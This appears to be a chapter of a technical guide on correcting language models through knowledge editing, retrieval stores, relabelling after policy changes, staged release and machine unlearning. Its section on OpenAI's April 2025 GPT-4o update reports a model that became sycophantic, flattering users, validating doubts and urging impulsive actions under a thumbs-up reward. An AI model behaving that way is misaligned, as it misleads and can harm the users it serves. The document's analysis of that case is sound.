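As corrections accumulate, each new edit can damage earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10%. ROME and MEMIT, its extension to many facts, produced almost no correct answers. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%.

Newer methods hold up better over many edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) proposes GLIME, which replays a few earlier edits with each new one and steers changes away from directions that earlier edits used. It also trains on general preference data to keep the model's answers fluent. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after a long series of edits. All rows use free-form answers except the multiple-choice one.

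| | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited facts, original wording | 60% | 83% |
| Edited facts, reworded | 51% | 80% |
| Multiple-choice questions about the edits | 43% | 63% |
| Questions that need several steps | 8% | 18% |
| Unrelated questions | 21% | 38% |

After a GLIME edit, the model usually gives the new fact even when the question is reworded, but it can seldom reason from that fact. For example, if an edit changes a person's employer, the model often fails to infer which city that person now works in.

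The low scores on unrelated questions are harder to interpret, because tests of side effects can be misleading. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 questions from one standard test. Only about a third of its answers matched the official ones, so a model can lose points even if no edit has damaged it. Other tests are too lenient because they check only whether the model still prefers the old answer to one particular alternative. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit.

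Later training can undo a successful edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, fine-tuned edited models on general question-answering tasks, using 254 combinations of models, methods and settings. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the edits' success rate from 93% to 50%. The loss was smaller for 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, an older model, where LoRA reduced the rate from 99% to 85% and full fine-tuning hardly changed it. Training only the unedited layers removed even more edits than training every layer. Developers should therefore make edits after all other training and test them again whenever the model changes.

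### Retrieval step by step

Retrieval avoids these problems by keeping the new fact outside the weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, present a version called LightEdit. For the Arizona deadline, it would work like this:

1. The developers add a sentence with the current rule to a store of corrections.
2. When a voter asks a question, a search model picks the entries closest to it in meaning.
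3. A second, small model judges whether each entry is relevant to the question and discards the rest.
4. The software puts the remaining entries in the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.
5. If no entries remain, the original model answers as if the store did not exist.

LightEdit also lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. Suppose that, with the new rule in the prompt, the model gives the old answer a probability of 0.5 and the new one 0.4. Halving the old answer's probability to 0.25 makes the new answer the more likely of the two.

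Jung and colleagues tested LightEdit on Counterfact, a dataset of false statements that contradict what models have learned:

| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| ROME | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 71% | 64% | 53% |
| LightEdit | 100% | 81% | 98% |

The lead over the editing methods is large, but the conditions were favourable. The store contained a short, clear statement of every fact covered by the questions, while a chatbot that searches the web has to find such statements itself. The scores may also be higher than they would be if the model had to write its own answers. On another dataset, ZsRE, AlphaEdit scored 91% in these tests but only 54% in the GLIME tests, where the model had to do so.

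### When retrieval fails

If the search misses the relevant entry, the model answers from what it learned in training. This fallback keeps LightEdit from changing unrelated answers, but a voter who writes "my ballot got flagged" may receive the old deadline without warning. For questions about rules that change, the developers could instead have the chatbot say that it found no current source.

The search may also find an outdated source, which can be worse than finding nothing, as Dai and colleagues showed in tests with old news articles. It helps to store a date with each entry and to remove the old entry when a new one replaces it.

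Removing an outdated fact from the prompt for only one turn is not enough. In Smith (2026), *Interview with Minji Park*, Park describes a test with 44 conversations in which a user gave an assistant some information and later changed it. At first, deleting the old line from the prompt worked as well as retracting it in the assistant's stored memory. On the next turn, however, the deleted line returned in 31 conversations and the retracted line in none. This happened largely because the software rebuilt the prompt from a memory that still held the old line. A developer who tests only the first answer would miss the problem.

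Finally, the right passage can conflict with what the model learned in training or with other passages, as may have happened in Guan and colleagues' tests on medical guidelines. Davidson and colleagues point out that choosing between passages requires the model to identify which statement is true. Suppressing the answer learned in training, as LightEdit does, helps only if the retrieved passage is right; otherwise, it can suppress a correct answer.

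### Which route suits which fact?

Retrieval is the best choice for facts that change often, expire or need a source, such as voting deadlines, prices and medical guidelines. Developers can correct an entry in minutes, or delete it when a temporary law expires. Retrieval also suits obscure facts, which small models store poorly.

Training makes more sense for lasting changes that affect many kinds of answer, such as a new word or the reclassification of Pluto as a dwarf planet. A model with access to search could still get the number of planets wrong in a quiz if it didn't look up Pluto. Such changes can usually wait for the next broad update, when the model can be trained on varied documents that explain the change and its consequences.

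Editing has a narrow role. It could suit a few isolated facts in a model that runs without a search system, for example on a device that is often offline. Developers would need to test each edit with free-form answers, questions that mention the old answer and questions about related facts. For the Arizona deadline, a dated entry in a store of corrections takes less work and is easier to undo.

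## What should change when labels or labelling rules prove mistaken?

Unlike correcting a voting deadline, which changes one answer, correcting the standard people used to judge the examples can change thousands. Suppose the news site's editors decide to allow harsh mockery of politicians because their abuse policy has been hiding fair criticism.

The editors write the policy, someone turns it into instructions, labellers apply the instructions to comments, and the developers use the labels to train and test the filter. A chatbot is built in similar steps, with written principles at the start and a reward model between the labels and the finished model. To act on a new insight, the developers look for the earliest step that conflicts with it, then change that step and everything that depends on it.

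| What the developers discover | Where the correction starts | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers marked threats as acceptable, against the instructions | Labels | Test set, filter |
| The instructions define abuse more broadly than the policy, as Jigsaw's did | Instructions | Labels, test set, filter |
| The policy hides fair criticism | Policy | Instructions, labels, test set, filter |
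| A chatbot flatters users, although its written principles discourage this | Rewards used in training | Chatbot, and a new test for flattery |

If the editors only rewrite the policy, the filter hides the same comments as before. If the developers retrain it on corrected labels but leave the labelling instructions unchanged, labellers will apply the old rule to the next batch. An uncorrected test set is harder to notice. If the revision changes 8% of the labels, a filter that follows the new policy perfectly scores 92% on the old test, while one that follows the old policy perfectly scores 100%, so the developers would keep the wrong filter. Similarly, training a chatbot with an unchanged reward model still reinforces responses that rated well under the old labels.

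Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, simulated a policy change with 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, which moderators had sorted into four levels of antagonism between men and women. Experts then wrote four exemptions, such as one for factual remarks about a single person, and these changed 20% of the labels. A fine-tuned classifier's average precision and recall fell from about 77% to 65%. A classifier that kept applying the old policy would still be right on about 77% of the unaffected posts, or 62% of all posts, and on a few others by luck. Continued use of the old policy could therefore explain almost the whole drop.

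### How much to relabel

The site's developers first need to know how many labels the revision affects. They draw 500 of the 100,000 comments at random and have labellers judge them under the new rules. Suppose 40 labels change, or 8%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or about 2.4 percentage points, so relabelling all the comments would probably change between 5,600 and 10,400 labels. Some of the 40 may have changed only because different people judged them. If a second group relabels the same 500 comments under the old rules and 3% change, the revision accounts for about 5 of the 8 percentage points.

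Suppose the revision does affect 8,000 labels, and a search for likely cases returns 20,000 comments that include 7,200 of them. With three labellers per comment, the options compare as follows:

| | Judgments needed | Labels that still follow the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 300,000 | None |
| Relabel likely cases | 60,000 | About 800 |
| Relabel 10,000 random comments and discard the rest | 30,000 | None, but 90% of the examples are gone |

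Lu and colleagues suggest finding likely cases by taking typical examples of what the new rule covers, retrieving similar posts, and adding a keyword search for the people or groups concerned. Moderators then check each result. The site can test its search on the 40 comments whose labels changed in the random sample, as long as the developers did not design the search around them. If the search finds 36 of the 40, it catches about 90% of the affected comments, give or take 9 percentage points.

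As with other label errors, the harm from the 800 missed labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers whose developers had found only some of the bad training data. In one test, they labelled half of the cat pictures "dog" and half of the dog pictures "cat", a confusion that a misread guideline could also cause. The more of these mistakes they found and removed, the more retraining helped. In another test, they added a small white patch to 1% of the images and gave them all the same wrong label. Removing the altered images they had found and retraining brought no improvement until they had found more than 80% of them. If the site's 800 missed comments mostly use a few mocking nicknames that the search didn't cover, the filter could likewise keep hiding those nicknames.

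Starting again with 10,000 comments would avoid keeping labels from the old policy, but it would cut the number of Turkish comments from 1,000 to about 100. For this revision, relabelling only the comments that are probably affected seems best for the training data, because comments about politicians are easy to find. The site should relabel the whole test set, because any old labels left there would reward a model for following the old policy. If the editors had raised the threshold for every kind of insult, a search would be much less useful, and a smaller new dataset would make more sense.

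*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling old data is often impractical and describes giving the written policy directly to a language model instead, so that editing the text changes the model's decisions. On the Xiaohongshu posts, a model that received the policy without examples averaged only about 50% before the change and 46% after it. Lu and colleagues did better by storing labelled cases outside the model. Their system finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post and takes a vote among those that are similar enough to decide its label. With the stored labels updated, its averages fell only from about 84% to 83%. This avoids retraining, but people still have to relabel the affected cases.

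### Dataset versions

Once a dataset contains labels from before and after a revision of the labelling rules, developers need to know which rules each label follows, so every label should carry the version number of its rules. Developers can also save each state of the dataset as a numbered version that never changes, with a list of the labels that differ from the previous version and the reason for each change.

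Labelling rules can change without announcement. For the Bluesky benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two labellers disagreed on 31 posts from a random sample. They settled 21 by discussion, which also led to more precise guidelines for the remaining posts. Datasets from other organisations can also follow different rules. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gives examples of images labelled "violence" in an existing dataset but acceptable under the project's own policy.

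### Comparing versions item by item

Suppose the developers retrain the filter and run both versions on the 10,000 relabelled test comments. The new version corrects 400 of the old version's mistakes but gets 300 comments wrong that the old version got right. The overall gain of one percentage point in accuracy hides these new errors. If most of the 300 are in Turkish, the update has shifted errors onto a small group of readers. The developers should therefore sort the newly wrong comments by language and topic, and read some of them.

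The counts also show whether the gain could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the number of newly right answers minus the number of newly wrong ones would have a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. Here the difference is 400 − 300 = 100, which is nearly four standard deviations (√700 ≈ 26). On a test of 500 comments, the same percentages would give a difference of 20 − 15 = 5, which is less than one standard deviation (√35 ≈ 6).

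A new model version can score much higher overall and still fail many items that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B on a large set of mathematics problems, yet it failed 20% of the problems that the older model had solved.

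Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so comparing them on one attempt per question is noisy. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked the same two models 2,000 questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but answers got reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology and lost ground in physics. Comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes.

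Some of these "reliable" changes are probably due to chance, because Cacioli used one estimate of noise for all questions. By that estimate, a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions get a question right half the time, their scores on it will differ by at least that much in about half of all comparisons. However, the median change was five answers in ten, which chance rarely produces.

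### Staged release and return to the old model

A test set can't contain everything readers will post, so the site should introduce the new filter gradually. At first, the new filter scores live comments while the old one still makes the decisions. People need to label only the comments on which the two disagree, since exactly one filter must be right about each. If they disagree on 700 of 10,000 comments a day, labelling 500 of those shows how often the new filter is right when they disagree, to within about 4 percentage points. A random sample of 500 from all comments would contain only about 35 disagreements. If the results are good, the new filter can decide 1% of comments, then 10%, and eventually all of them.

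The developers should keep the old filter ready and decide in advance what would make them return to it. If the policy has changed, though, going back would also restore the old policy, so the site could instead send comments about politicians to moderators until the new filter works.

Sheng and Lu tried sending only the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to go wrong back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another, and fell by 0.3 points in a third. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but gave wrong answers to other requests that the new model had got right. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers had already seen the data when they chose the warning signs for picking requests.

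### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

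Adding a new reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from users' ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence against sycophancy because people often like flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

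The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the fault lay in the rewards and tests, and the written standard did not need to change. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce an optional early trial for users, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither reports an experiment that removed only the new reward, so it is uncertain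 how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

### Removing data from a trained model

Relabelling makes sense for comments that the site still wants to use, but some data should not be in the training set at all, for example because a reader has a legal right to have personal information deleted. The most reliable remedy is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch on the rest. This is very expensive for a large language model, so researchers have developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the existing model.

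Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should have a strict meaning. If D is the training data and F the part to remove, unlearning succeeds when

distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The distance can compare the models' weights or their behaviour, averaged over the randomness of training. A model that merely refuses to discuss F does not meet this definition.

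In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning lasts. They took a version of Llama 2 7B trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and applied three methods to make it forget ten of them. With enough unlearning steps, the model stopped giving these authors' names. The researchers then fine-tuned it on harmless data. Questions about other authors' names often brought the forgotten names back, sometimes after only a few steps. Questions about the ten authors' birthplaces or jobs had a much weaker effect, even though this text contained their names. Questions about other people could not have taught the model the ten names, so it must have kept that information after unlearning. Rewording the data in many ways before unlearning reduced the problem.

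Content that a model has forgotten can return without further training when its weights are compressed. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found that 4-bit compression restored forgotten content in models that had passed checks at 16 bits, while 8-bit compression did not.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic obstacle for methods that use only the data to be removed, F. One common method of this kind, gradient ascent, reverses training by raising the loss on F. Suppose a model is a single number θ with loss (θ − y)². Each step of size η changes θ to θ + 2η(θ − y), so the gap between two models with different values of θ grows by a factor of 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05, a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. Two models that saw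 the same data in a different order start with such a gap, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to the retrained model.

Yu and colleagues proved this for a form of linear regression and saw the same divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of training. Their result does not cover methods that also use the remaining data. But *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), still finds too little evidence that removal survives later updates. The news site can avoid the problem because its filter is small enough to retrain.

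### Is the new view a correction?

Developers can use these methods to introduce a worse standard as easily as a better one, so someone has to judge whether a new view is an improvement. Some changes are clearly corrections, because they follow from new facts and a standard the site already has. If the policy bans slurs and "turnip" has become one, new comments that use it as an insult need the label "abusive", whatever people think of the policy. Allowing mockery of politicians, by contrast, gives more weight to open debate and less to civility, and someone who prefers the opposite balance has not made a mistake.

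The editors can tell these cases apart by showing the new facts to people who supported the old labels. If those people change their answers after learning what "turnip" now means, the disagreement was about a fact. If they understand the argument for mockery and still object, the editors are choosing between values and should say so.

A fixed written standard is one way to settle such choices. Commenters then know what to expect, labellers can apply the rule consistently, and developers can test the filter against it. A written standard can also help developers avoid a popular mistake, as when the Model Spec gave OpenAI grounds for rejecting behaviour that trial users had liked. But a standard reflects the views of its writers, and if nobody can revise it, their errors stay in it.

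Repeated consultation gives the people affected a say and can pick up changes in language and values. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it was exploring broader, democratic feedback on ChatGPT's default behaviour. But a new panel can differ from the last one by chance. If 55 of 100 readers accept a kind of comment one year and 47 of another 100 accept it the next, the fall of 8 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of 7. A majority can also outvote the few people an insult targets. The form of consultation matters too, since thumbs-up ratings also record what users want, but only at the moment they read a reply.

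A third approach is to set different standards for different users. OpenAI argued that a single default could not suit 500 million people a week, and planned to let them choose among several personalities. This works best when the choice mainly affects the person who makes it. For example, the site could let readers hide mild insults from their own screens, but it could not treat threats this way, because the target also has an interest in what other people see. Even a private choice can do harm if a user in distress picks a chatbot that agrees with everything, and OpenAI limited its offer to adjustments that are safe and feasible. Each additional standard also needs its own tests.

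For the news site, a written rule seems right for threats and slurs, while personal settings could cover mild rudeness. Mockery of politicians falls in between, since everyone sees the same comment but reasonable readers disagree about it. The editors could consult readers on it once a year and change the rule only if the shift in opinion is larger than chance would explain. If they store the reasons and objections with the dataset version, their successors can reverse the change without guessing which labels it affected.
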